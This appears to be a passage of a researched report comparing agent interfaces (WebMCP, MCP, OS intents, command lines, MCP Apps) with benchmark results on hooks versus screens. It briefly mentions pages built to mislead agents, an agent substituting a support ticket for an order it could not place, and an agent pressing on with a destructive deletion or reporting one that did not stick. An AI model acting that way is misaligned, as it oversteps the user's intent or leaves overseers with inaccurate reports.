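Despite the uncertainty, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by August 2026, according to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026). ChatGPT's built-in browser supports it, according to *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026). Yoav Weiss, who was adding it to Shopify's storefronts, said in the W3C review that the storefronts had hooks for searching the catalogue, showing a product variant and managing orders.

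The team behind WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. In its response, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team argues that if an agent can't work out how to use a page, the developer should improve the page's labels and structure. This would also help people who use screen readers. The team adds that a hook's description doesn't guarantee what the hook does, so an agent could still choose the wrong hook or be misled.

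Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had not settled its position by early November. Farolino (2026) reports that Mozilla agreed that agents seem to need a separate set of actions and supported the JavaScript version in particular. He is one of the people promoting WebMCP, so he is not a neutral source, and in October he was still working with Mozilla on changes to win its support.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group was also divided. In an interim comment on 26 October, it recognised that WebMCP addresses a real problem, that agents can be slow and unreliable when they operate web pages. But its members worried about a "web for agents", with functions that people can't see or reach. Some wanted the designers to finish the version for forms first. The user can see the same form that the agent calls, so what the user sees and what the agent can do are less likely to differ.

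Idan Levin, a commenter in the review, made the best case against relying on better page structure alone. An agent that only understands the page better still has to read, click, wait and read again. Developers could enrich the structure until it describes every action with its arguments and effects, but they would then have built a set of hooks. Levin's company publishes a benchmark of WebMCP, but his argument doesn't depend on the benchmark's results.

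It doesn't address the concern about hidden functions, though. A developer can register a hook that has no matching button, and the user may never learn that it exists. Developers could avoid this by letting the user do through the page whatever the agent can do through a hook.

### Assistants built into the operating system

Operating systems have a similar mechanism for installed applications. The developer declares actions in the application, the operating system indexes them, and an assistant such as Siri or Gemini can call them.

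Apple's version, App Intents, came out in 2022 with iOS 16 and the matching version of macOS. Each action is a short piece of code in Apple's programming language, Swift:

```
struct ArchiveNote: AppIntent {
  static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Archive Note"

  @Parameter(title: "Note")
  var note: NoteEntity

  func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
    try await archiveNote(note.id)
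    return .result()
  }
}
```

In `NoteEntity`, the developer describes a note and provides a way to look one up, so the system can turn "my Lisbon note" into a particular note before calling `perform`. Apple's developer tools collect these declarations when they build the application, so the system can list its actions without starting it. When the user requests an action, the system can start the application in the background. The same intents appear in Shortcuts, where people combine actions into their own routines, so developers had a reason to write them before assistants could make much use of them.

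Apple announced in June 2024 that a new version of Siri would use App Intents to act inside applications, but postponed that version in March 2025. By August 2026, according to Farolino, Siri's AI features operated Mac applications only through App Intents. He argued that this supported WebMCP, because Siri could have worked on the screen instead, using the accessibility information that Mac applications are known for.

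This is hard to reconcile with the WebKit team's objection to a similar design for web pages. The cases differ because people choose which applications to install and Apple reviews those it distributes through its store, whereas any web page, including one made to deceive agents, can register a hook. But the comparison still weakens the claim that good labels and structure are enough for an agent.

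Google introduced AppFunctions with Android 16 in 2025. The developer marks a function with `@AppFunction`, and the development tools generate a schema from it. Android indexes the functions of each installed application. An assistant can search this index and call a function if it has a permission that Android reserves for trusted callers. In February 2026, Google presented an example on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, in which Gemini finds pictures by calling a function in Samsung's Gallery application.

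Microsoft has two systems. The first, App Actions on Windows, which it introduced in May 2025, lets an application list its actions in a file, along with the kinds of input each accepts. Windows can then offer a suitable action when the user selects a picture or some text. The second is for agents and uses MCP. An application can add an MCP server to a registry on the computer, where agents can find it without the user entering its details by hand. Microsoft released a public preview of this registry in November 2025, along with servers for working with files and changing Windows settings.

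### Command-line tools

An application with a command-line interface can offer its actions without any new protocol. An agent with shell access can run `notes --help` to list the commands and `notes archive --help` to see the arguments for `archive`. The developer can also write a short text file of instructions for agents.

The commands run under the user's account and can use any login the program has saved. This makes them convenient, but a shell gives an agent much more than the commands of one application. An agent that runs `notes archive` can usually also run `rm`, the standard Mac and Linux command for deleting files, which bypasses the trash. An MCP server for the notes application would offer only the hooks its developer had listed.

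An application can use several channels at once. They compare as follows:

| Channel | Where the code runs | Whose credentials it uses | Must the application be open? | How an agent discovers the hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server on the web | On the company's machines | Usually a token that the user has granted to the agent | No | The user adds the server's address, and the client requests a list |
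| MCP server on the user's computer | In a separate program that the client starts | Credentials stored on the computer | Only if the server works through the running application | The user adds the server or, on Windows, the agent can check the registry; the client then requests a list |
| WebMCP | In the open web page | The user's login in the browser | Yes | The agent visits the page and gets a list from the browser |
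| App Intents and AppFunctions | In the installed application | Normally the account that the user has signed in to there | No, the system can start it | The assistant uses the system's index of installed applications |
| Command line | In a program that the shell starts | The user's account on the computer and any saved login | Only if the command works through the running application | The agent reads the help text or instructions, or knows the commands from training |

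## What does a screen provide that a hook does not?

A hook bypasses the screen, which not only carries out actions but also shows people what they are about to change and what happened afterwards. GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track their work, documents how to delete a project through the screen and through a hook, so the two are easy to compare.

### Deleting a project

On the screen, the user first opens the project and sees its files, its description and the number of saved changes. According to GitLab's *Manage projects*, the options in the Actions menu depend on the project's state. An active project has options such as Archive, Transfer and Delete, while one already awaiting deletion has Restore and Delete permanently. Choosing Delete opens a dialog where the user must type the project's name to confirm. The project then moves to a list of inactive projects, with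 a label and a deletion date. On GitLab.com, that date is 30 days away, and the user can click Restore until then.

GitLab's *UX*, a proposal last edited in November 2025, divides every deletion into a trigger, a confirmation and feedback. The confirmation warns users how many items the deletion will affect. The proposal also calls for an Undo button in the notice that appears afterwards.

A bare hook for the same action accepts an identifier, deletes the project and returns nothing. Returning nothing is common practice, and Google's *Standard methods*, part of the company's design rules for APIs, prescribes an empty response for most permanent deletions. The table shows what a bare hook leaves out and how a developer could add it.

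| What the screen shows | What a bare hook provides | How a hook could return it as data |
|---|---|---|
| Before: which project is selected | Only the identifier that the agent supplies | A lookup that returns the project's name, path and owner |
| Before: which buttons are missing or disabled | Nothing until a call fails | A list of the actions allowed in the project's current state |
| Before: what else the deletion will affect | Nothing | A preview with counts and a sample of the items |
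| During: a confirmation | Nothing | A question for the user, which the client must answer before the server acts |
| After: a visible result | An empty response | The project's new state and the date of permanent deletion |
| After: an undo button | Nothing | The name of a restore hook and the deadline for using it |

Google's rules contain several of these pieces. If a project has other items inside it, the server must refuse to delete it unless the caller sets an option called `force`. Google's *Change validation* describes another option, `validate_only`, with which the server checks a request and returns the response it would have given, without acting on it. When a caller wants to delete many items at once without `force`, Google has the server return a count and a sample of their names. For reversible deletions, Google's *Soft delete* requires the server to return the deleted item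 along with the time of its permanent erasure. A hook that combined these ideas could work like this:

```
PREVIEW
  delete_project(project_id: 123456, validate_only: true)
  returns:
    path:          "alex/my-project"
    also_deletes:  {"issues": 214, "merge_requests": 38}
    version:       "a91f"

DELETE
  delete_project(project_id: 123456, version: "a91f")
  returns:
    state:         "pending deletion"
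    purge_time:    "2027-01-04"
    undo_with:     "restore_project"
```

The agent copies the `version` value from the preview into the deletion call. If a colleague changes the project in the meantime, the value no longer matches and the server rejects the call.

GitLab's actual hook falls in between. An ordinary deletion through GitLab's *Projects API* requires only the project's identifier, with no preview or typed name. But the 30-day period still applies on GitLab.com, a field in each project's data gives the deletion date, and a separate call restores the project.

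Even a complete set of data doesn't fully replace the screen, because the data goes to the model, not the user. A user who thought this was an empty test project would probably stop on seeing 214 issues. An agent may read the same number and carry on, since the user told it to delete the project and didn't say it should be empty.

### What an agent gains from a hook

With a hook, the agent has to specify the project in the call. On the screen, Delete acts on whichever project is open, and an agent working from a screenshot has to work out which one that is. But a project number like 123456 in a call is harder for people to check than a name, and one wrong digit could identify a different project. GitLab reduces this risk for immediate deletion by requiring the project's full path as well.

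Hooks also have more stable names than buttons do. GitLab's designers proposed renaming the button "Delete project immediately" to "Delete permanently" and moving the buttons in the administrators' area into a menu. Neither change would affect the API call. API names can change too, but usually with more notice. For example, GitLab has replaced the field `marked_for_deletion_at` with `marked_for_deletion_on` but still returns both.

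A hook can accept a list of 20 projects and delete them all in one call. If three deletions fail, the server can return an error for each. Google's rules for batch deletion include this arrangement. The owner can also set separate permissions and limits for each hook. Zhang and colleagues consider this safer than letting an agent operate a screen, where it may find a destructive button by accident.

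### Does the same call always have the same effect?

Wang and colleagues define an agent interface partly by "deterministic execution", which would mean that the same call always has the same effect. Some of GitLab's hooks come close to this. Archiving a project is idempotent, so repeating the call has the same effect as making it once. But a call to delete a project immediately erases it only if someone has already marked it for deletion, so the effect depends on what happened earlier.

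After an ordinary deletion request, GitLab keeps the project for a waiting period, and a background job then removes it. If the user who requested the deletion has lost access by then, for instance by leaving the project, the job restores the project instead, even though the agent has already reported that it deleted the project.

The data an agent uses to check its work can also mislead it. One field in GitLab's API shows whether a project's Service Desk, a customer support feature, is on. The field is false if the administrator hasn't configured incoming email, even when the project's own setting is on. An agent that turned on the setting and then checked this field would conclude that its call had failed, and might keep trying.

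A button that runs the same code as the hook has the same problems. The hook only removes the uncertainty about how to reach that code, such as which menu to open. The model may also choose different hooks from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues' looser standard of consistency for an "invocable capability" is more realistic, but it assumes the same inputs and environment. In GitLab's case, the environment includes who will still have access in a month, which an agent can't look up.

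### What the user loses

A screen shows people things they didn't ask about. Someone about to delete a project may notice an "Archived" badge or an unfamiliar folder among the files. An agent that has only the project's identifier won't see either unless it requests the project's details first.

People are also slow, which gives them time to notice mistakes. GitLab's *Ability to immediately remove a project scheduled for delayed deletion* contains a proposal in which the user types the project's name and then, in a second dialog, types "Yes, delete permanently". According to the proposal, this would make it basically impossible to delete a project by accident. Someone deleting 20 projects this way would have many chances to spot a wrong name. An agent using hooks can make 20 calls in seconds, and one using the screen can type the confirmations just as easily. A limit on deletions per hour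 would slow down both.

Zhang and colleagues consider transparency an advantage of the screen. The user can watch each click and step in, whereas an agent that calls functions works in the background and often shows only the final result. This helps only if the user is watching, and few people will want to watch an agent click through a long task. For checking the work afterwards, a list of calls such as `delete_project(123456)` is more useful than a recording of clicks. Hooks can also be transparent during the task, because the program around the model can display that list while the agent works.

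### The terminal as a model

De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that the text window in which programmers type commands already suits both people and agents. His poster for a workshop on human-computer interaction identifies three properties behind this, which he thinks every interface for agents should have:

- **Representational compatibility:** the agent and the interface use the same format. A language model produces text and a terminal accepts text, so there is no need to interpret a picture.
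- **Transparency:** the user can read the agent's plan, its actions and their results in one stream, and approve a change at the point where it appears.
- **Low barriers to participation:** the user can write "find all Python files larger than 1MB" without knowing the command for it.

By this standard, a raw API has only the first property, because it suits the agent but the user cannot follow the work. A graphical interface can gain all three with some effort. De Masi suggests giving agents structured descriptions of the screen, logging every click, and showing a plan that the user can edit before the agent starts.

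De Masi's main evidence is that competing coding products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's agent mode, have all settled on a stream of text. But programmers already work with text and can read the commands. Someone who doesn't program could request a file search in plain English and not understand the command the agent proposes, so they can give instructions more easily than they can supervise. He acknowledges that he draws mainly on software development and that visual work needs more than text. He proposes an experiment in which people oversee the same task through a text stream and through a replay of the screen, to measure how accurately they intervene.

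### Why keep the screen?

The most practical reason to keep screens is that nearly every application for people has one. Zhang and colleagues recommend screen-based agents for old or proprietary software whose owner won't or can't add hooks, and for drawing and animation, where the work itself is visual. A developer can also write a hook that operates a screen. For an old accounting program, a function called `GenerateReport` could accept two dates and click through the menus. The agent then makes one simple call, but the function may stop working when the menus change.

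Screens are also better when the user has to choose. If a query returns hundreds of rows, a person may want to sort them, filter by date and open a few. In a text conversation, each of these steps takes another message. Salkever expects agents to do the searching and mechanical work, and people to return for choices that are easier to make visually.

### How MCP Apps put a screen in the conversation

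MCP Apps, an official extension announced in January (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lets a hook return an interactive screen inside the agent's conversation. The developer adds the address of a small web page to the hook's definition. When the model calls the hook, the client fetches this page and displays it in a sandbox, so the page cannot read the rest of the client's window or the user's cookies. The page receives the hook's result and can call other hooks on the same server through the client.

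Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test projects. The agent calls a hook named `review_projects`, and a table appears in the conversation with each project's name, its last activity and a checkbox. The user ticks three projects and clicks Delete, and the page then calls a second hook:

```
{
  "name": "delete_selected_projects",
  "description": "Delete the projects ticked in the table",
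  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "resourceUri": "ui://projects/review.html",
      "visibility": ["app"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `visibility` line hides the hook from the model so that only the page can call it, as Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* explains with a shopping cart example. Here, the agent can find the projects, but a person has to click Delete. This works only if the client applies the label and the agent has no other way to delete them.

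The developer decides what the model sees of the result. In a talk summarised in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, two Anthropic engineers recommend sending a short text to the model and the full data to the page. The page can also send the model updates on what the user is looking at. The engineers' PDF viewer sends the client a picture of the current PDF page each time the user turns to a new one. The client passes on only the latest picture, and only when the user next writes a message, so the model can answer a question about "this page".

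Not every client can display these screens, so the hook must also return useful text. Claude, the agent Goose and a preview version of Visual Studio Code supported the extension at launch. Model Context Protocol's list of supporting clients has since grown to include Microsoft 365 Copilot and several others. The sandbox limits what a page can reach, but it can't stop a dishonest developer from labelling a Delete button "Archive".

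### What hooks cost the application's owner

When a company maintains two interfaces, one can easily fall behind the other, as happened at GitLab. The company was about to make delayed deletion the default in version 16.0. Users could still delete a project immediately on the screen by deleting it twice, but the API for projects had no equivalent, according to GitLab's *Add double deletion requirement to API*. A developer later added that option in GitLab's *Allow immediate deletion of projects using API*.

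The owner also has to keep the documentation consistent and help users whose agents get things wrong. GitLab's *glab repo delete*, the command-line manual page for the same action, warns that the deletion is irreversible, but the API documentation describes a waiting period and a way to restore the project. An agent that read only the manual page might tell a user that a project was lost when it was still recoverable.

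Owners also lose some control over what users see. GitLab's designers want the warning before a permanent deletion to include a link to instructions for exporting the data. If an agent carries out the deletion, the user sees whatever the model writes, which may not include the link. MCP Apps give the owner a screen again, but inside someone else's product. The client controls what the screen is allowed to do, and the Anthropic engineers advise developers to match the client's colours and style so that the screen looks like part of it.

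Zhang and colleagues report that mobile developers often restrict outside access to their APIs to keep control of their "private ecosystems". They cite no survey of developers, but some companies openly want to move users away from separate applications. In the MCP Apps announcement, Andrew Harvard of Block, which created Goose, predicts that people will work through "one trusted agent" instead of switching between products. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, similarly predicts that control will pass from the application that displays the work to the system that holds the underlying data.

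Agents may remove a small developer's reason to build an application. In *Bring-your-own-agent breaks the app*, Welty (2026) describes planning a new version of his meal planner and realising that his own agent might do the job without it. He found an exception in following hundreds of news feeds, where the agent would still need ordinary software to fetch the items, remove duplicates and record which ones he had read.

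## Do agents do better with hooks than with screens?

The first experiments favoured hooks. In *Beyond Browsing*, first circulated in 2024, Song and colleagues tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitations of real websites. Agents with access to the sites' APIs completed more tasks than agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports that AXIS, a 2024 system, significantly reduced the time agents needed by giving them ready-made functions for desktop applications.

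Later results are mixed, largely because experiments that replace a screen with hooks usually change something else too. For example, the hooks may cover fewer actions than the screen, or the agent may run inside a different program.

### Four interfaces to the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers, mostly for computer parts and electronics. The 91 tasks included finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest games console of a certain kind, and completing a purchase. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) attempted the tasks through four interfaces:

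- **HTML:** The agent reads the accessibility tree of each page, clicks links and fills in forms. It gets no screenshots, because they had lowered its scores in earlier tests.
- **Retrieval (RAG):** A search engine collects the pages of all four shops in advance. The agent queries this engine and calls functions to fill the cart and pay.
- **MCP:** Each shop has its own server with hooks for searching, filling the cart and paying. The names of the hooks and the format of the results differ from shop to shop.
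- **NLWeb:** Each shop accepts questions in plain language, such as "laptops under $1000 with 16GB RAM", and returns products in a format that all the shops share. The agent fills the cart and pays through MCP.

The table gives averages across the four models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit when an agent finds only some of the right products or adds wrong ones. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and AI companies charge for.

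| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Retrieval | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The HTML agent was about five times slower than the others. It took 23 steps per task on average, and the model had to read many pages.

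The HTML agent's lower success rate is harder to interpret because that agent used each shop's ordinary search box, while the other three used a newer search method that matches texts by meaning. Shops could use the newer method in their search boxes too, and the HTML agent would then probably find more of the right products.

The 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or paying depend less on search. Averaged over the four models, the HTML agent completed about 77% of them and the MCP agent about 82%, a difference of less than one task. GPT-4.1 completed all of them through the web pages but only 73% through MCP. The MCP agent took about a third as long as the HTML agent. It used slightly more tokens, roughly 178,000 per task against 163,000, partly because the hook for adding a product to the cart requires the product's identifier, and an agent that had only a web address first had to look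 the product up.

### Business software by terminal, MCP and browser

Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal services. They tested agents on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, 192 in GitLab and 207 in ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and orders. They built three agents and ran each with the same four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

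The web agent operated a browser. The MCP agent called tools from a popular open-source MCP server for each platform. The terminal agent typed commands into a shell, mostly to send requests to the platform's API. Like the MCP agent, it bypassed the screen, but it could use any action in the API, not just those available as MCP tools.

Depending on the model, the MCP agent completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, the web agent 69% to 80% and the terminal agent 73% to 79%. For three of the four models, the web and terminal agents were within about one percentage point of each other, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent completed 77.5% of the tasks and the web agent 68.9%.

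One task was to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow. The MCP agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead. The web agent had trouble with a page embedded inside another page. The terminal agent sent several faulty requests, used the error messages to correct them and placed the order.

The MCP server had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, so Bechard and colleagues also compared the agents on the 444 tasks, across all three platforms, that every agent could attempt. On those tasks, the MCP agent with Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 52%, up from 33%, while the terminal agent's stayed at 73%. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that were too narrow. A tool for creating an incident report, for example, might accept only a few of the dozens of fields in the API.

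To test this explanation, they replaced all the tools with a single function that could send any request to the platform's API:

```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

With this function and no terminal, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 79.2%, about the same as with the terminal. The MCP agent therefore scored low mainly because its servers offered too few of the platforms' actions, not because of MCP as a protocol.

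Some of those omissions may be sensible. The ERPNext server has no tool for deleting records, so the MCP agent failed the ten deletion tasks. An owner who didn't want agents to delete records would want that tool left out. The tests also checked only whether the agent had achieved the requested result, not whether it had changed anything else.

The screen still had advantages. ServiceNow lets administrators act as another user, a feature that depends on browser cookies. The web agent succeeded at this in 95% of attempts, while the terminal agent never did. The terminal agent was better at creating records with many fields and at tasks that required several linked documents. The two agents' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount in 11 of 18 task categories.

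### What a completed task costs

An agent that costs little per attempt can still cost a lot per completed task if it often fails. The average cost of a completed task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On ServiceNow, the MCP agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.76 per attempt and succeeded 11.5% of the time, so each completed task cost $6.61 on average. The terminal agent cost $0.78 per attempt but succeeded 73.6% of the time, so each completed task cost $1.06.

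The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 on all three platforms gives these results:

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | $0.51 | 32.9% | $1.55 |
| Web | $3.29 | 72.2% | $4.56 |
| Terminal | $0.56 | 72.7% | $0.77 |
| Single API function | $0.15 | 73.5% | $0.20 |

The same calculation can be done in tokens, which is useful because prices change. Fifty of the ServiceNow tasks involved creating a record through a form. Averaged over the four models, the terminal agent used 42,000 tokens per attempt and succeeded 89% of the time, or about 47,000 tokens per completed task. The web agent used 513,000 tokens per attempt and succeeded 67% of the time, or about 766,000 per completed task. The MCP agent used 59,000 tokens per attempt but succeeded only 2% of the time, or nearly three million per completed task. The last figure is very rough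 because it depends on four successes in 200 attempts.

These averages can't be used to predict the cost of retrying a particular task, because some tasks will fail every time. An agent with no tool for ordering an iPad, for example, can't order one however often it tries. The averages also leave out the work of noticing a failure and cleaning up after it. If that takes $5 of somebody's time per failure, the terminal agent's cost per completed task rises from $0.77 to $2.65, and the MCP agent's from $1.55 to $11.75. For most businesses, a higher success rate would be worth far more than a saving on tokens.

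### Desktop applications with incomplete commands

Agents did better with screens than with commands in *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the drawing program draw.io and the office suite LibreOffice. Each task had the same goal, starting state and final checks for both methods.

The screen agents worked from screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The command agents used CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages applications as command-line tools. They could inspect files in the shell but had to make all changes through the application's prepared commands, so they couldn't write a script to edit a file directly. An agent passed a task only if it passed every check:

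| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gap between the best agent of each kind, 59.1% against 48.2%, but these agents used different models. With the same model, the gap is 24 to 35 points. The surrounding programs also differed, since the command agents ran inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

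Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures of the best agent of each kind. About 94% of the command agent's failures happened because a command was missing or didn't work as documented. In one Audacity task, the agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording. The screen agents did this through the menus, but the commands didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

The screen agent failed because it got the sequence of steps wrong or couldn't find the right control. When a task called for a four-page diagram in draw.io, the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished, while the command agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly. Zhou and colleagues also gave the screen agent step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks. It became about 20% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

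The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the final checks. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair them until they could satisfy all the checks, and the command agent then completed 69.3% of the tasks. It averaged 163 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the best screen agent. Because the repairs were based on the same checks that determined the score, 69.3% is an upper limit, not a fair estimate for new tasks. Even with the repairs, the command agent trailed the best screen agent on web tasks (35% against 88%) and spreadsheets (42% against 61%).

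Many of these tasks came from *OpenComputer* (2026), which includes a less restricted comparison where the command agent could also write its own shell commands and Python scripts. On 343 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time with the screen and 67.2% with commands, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 24 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, but it makes sense that an agent does better when it can work around a missing command. Sonnet was much faster with commands, taking 141 seconds per task instead of 622.

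### A program that does the clicking

In *From Imperative to Declarative*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) come closest to testing the interface by itself. They left the applications unchanged and added a layer that lets an agent call the on-screen controls.

First, a program clicks through an application such as Word and uses the accessibility information in Windows to record which controls lead to which. The same control can have several meanings. For example, a colour in Word may apply to the text, its outline or its underline, depending on the menu that the user opened. The program therefore rearranges its record so that there is only one path to each entry. The model can then name the control it wants, and the program works out the clicks. To make the background of every slide blue in PowerPoint, the two methods look like this:

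```
Through the screen:
  click "Design"
  click "Format Background"
  click "Solid fill"
  click "Fill Color"
  click "Blue"
  click "Apply to All"

Through the added layer:
  visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])
```

Other functions move a scrollbar to a given position, select lines of text or return the contents of a control. The agent can still click and drag for anything the layer can't handle, such as freehand drawing.

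The test had 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, each run three times. Both versions of the agent used GPT-5 and ran inside UFO-2, Microsoft's framework for Windows agents. The layer raised the success rate from 44.4% to 74.1% and, in successful runs, reduced the average number of calls to the model from 8.2 to 4.6.

The agent with the layer had both the new functions and a map of the application, and most of the benefit came from the functions. When Wang, Li and Chen gave the agent the map without the functions, its success rate was 42.0%, slightly lower than with no map. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 17.3% to 23.5% with the map alone, and reached 43.2% with the functions.

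Nearly half of the failures without the layer came from trouble finding or operating a control. With the layer, about four fifths of the remaining failures came from misunderstandings of the task or of what a control does, which are problems that a better interface can't easily fix.

The result comes from few tasks and a single family of applications. The experiment also left out UFO-2's own functions for Office, so it doesn't show how the layer compares with hooks that developers have built. Mapping an application took up to three hours of computer time and about a day and a half of manual work, and the map works only for that version of the application. The layer could also save a change the user didn't want, because it closes any window in its way and chooses OK over Cancel where it can.

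### When tools add to the cost

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools help agents that can already use a browser. The researchers ran three existing systems on WebArena with five models, with and without each system's tools. Hybrid-Agent, the system from *Beyond Browsing*, uses APIs written by the developers of the websites' software. In the other two systems, a model wrote the tools after exploring the sites.

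| System | Who wrote the tools | Average tools per site | Change in success rate across the five models | Success rate of GPT-5 | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | Human developers | 437 | +12.4 to +19.6 points | 36.5% to 49.9% | More |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 88 | −2.4 to +2.1 points | 39.2% to 37.4% | About the same |
| WALT | GPT-5 mini | 8 | −2.0 to +4.9 points | 52.9% to 50.9% | Fewer |

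The finding from *Beyond Browsing* held up with newer models, since human-made APIs helped all five. But tools generally raised token use in all three systems, most of all in Hybrid-Agent. With hundreds of tools per site, the agent had to use tokens and take extra steps to find a suitable one and read about it.

SkillWeaver had fewer tools, but many were of little use. The model that wrote them tended to pack a long series of clicks into one tool for a very specific job, such as searching for a product and marking it as on sale. A large share of these tools went unused in every task. The agent sometimes called one with the wrong arguments and needed more steps to recover.

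Tools written by a model helped consistently only when the agent using them ran on a clearly weaker model than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues confirmed this by having GPT-5 write new tools for SkillWeaver on one of the sites. GPT-5 nano's success rate there rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, but GPT-5's own rate barely changed, from 43.4% to 44.5%. This is unsurprising because the tools mostly replay actions on the page that a strong model can already perform. An API from the site's developers can achieve the same result more directly.

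These costs are consistent with the savings on the WebMall shops and in ServiceNow, where the agents used hooks or the API instead of web pages. Lou and colleagues' agents had the tools in addition to the browser, so the model had to process both the pages and the tool descriptions.

### The program around the model

The same figures show that results depend heavily on the surrounding program. Without tools, GPT-5 completed 36.5% of the WebArena tasks in Hybrid-Agent and 52.9% in WALT. The programs differ in how they present pages and in the instructions they give the model, among other things. WALT without tools did slightly better than Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of them, so someone who compared only those two results could wrongly conclude that tools are useless.

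Token use can vary even more. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP with a command line in several coding agents on one software task. With MCP, Claude Code used 43% fewer input tokens, but Codex used 16 times as many. Each figure comes from only two to four completed runs, often with different models, and the paper treats the comparison as inconclusive. But the wide range is a reason not to generalise from a single agent.

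Some researchers therefore keep the task and the agent the same and vary only the interface, as in *A Decade in a Day* (2026). Others give MCP and the command line the same capabilities, as in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026).

### Agents with both hooks and a screen

When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 both a terminal and a browser on ServiceNow, it completed 72.1% of tasks, compared with 73.6% for the terminal alone. Sonnet completed 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser, so an agent that always chose the right interface would have completed 89.1%. With both available, Sonnet used the browser for 82% of its actions, even though its instructions recommended the terminal for work with data. It sometimes took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, which the terminal agent could do with a few requests.

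With both interfaces available, Opus 4.6 chose better between them and completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, compared with 79.1% with only the terminal and 77.6% with only the browser. Having both cost $2.57 per task, which was more than the terminal alone but less than the browser alone.

In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents with a screen and MCP tools also neglected the tools. Suitable tools existed for about three quarters of the tasks, but even the better of the two models called one in fewer than a quarter of them. In the media player VLC, nearly every task had a suitable tool, and neither model ever used one. Training may help. *CUA-Universe* (2026) trained a model in environments that offered both a screen and a command line. On 244 desktop tasks, the model completed 41 more with access to commands than with the screen alone, the largest gain of any model compared.

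### Has better screen use narrowed the gap?

Screen agents used to be much weaker. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop applications. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recounts that OpenAI considered this too unreliable for automating an operating system. Later models still struggled with some applications. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), which covers PowerPoint, the leading screen agents completed 39% to 45% of the tasks and did considerably worse than Claude Opus 4.5 working through code and commands.

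Bechard and colleagues' results suggest that the gap shrinks as models improve. With two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the terminal agent led the web agent by about 20 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two agents scored about the same. Weaker models probably lose more by using the screen because tasks take more steps there, and each step can go wrong.

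The most recent direct comparison comes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They built four programs for tasks such as moving through a 3D model of a building and marking objects in a video. An agent could operate each program through its screen or through a text API with the same operations. Both versions used the same model from Google's Gemini Flash series, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

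| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of a 3D scene | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Agents did better with the screen in two cases and worse in the other two, never by more than four points. But these programs are much simpler than Word or Excel, which have over 5,000 controls each, and the tasks are visual. For more conventional software, Aggarwal and Welleck cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the company NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. They also report that the gap has narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next.

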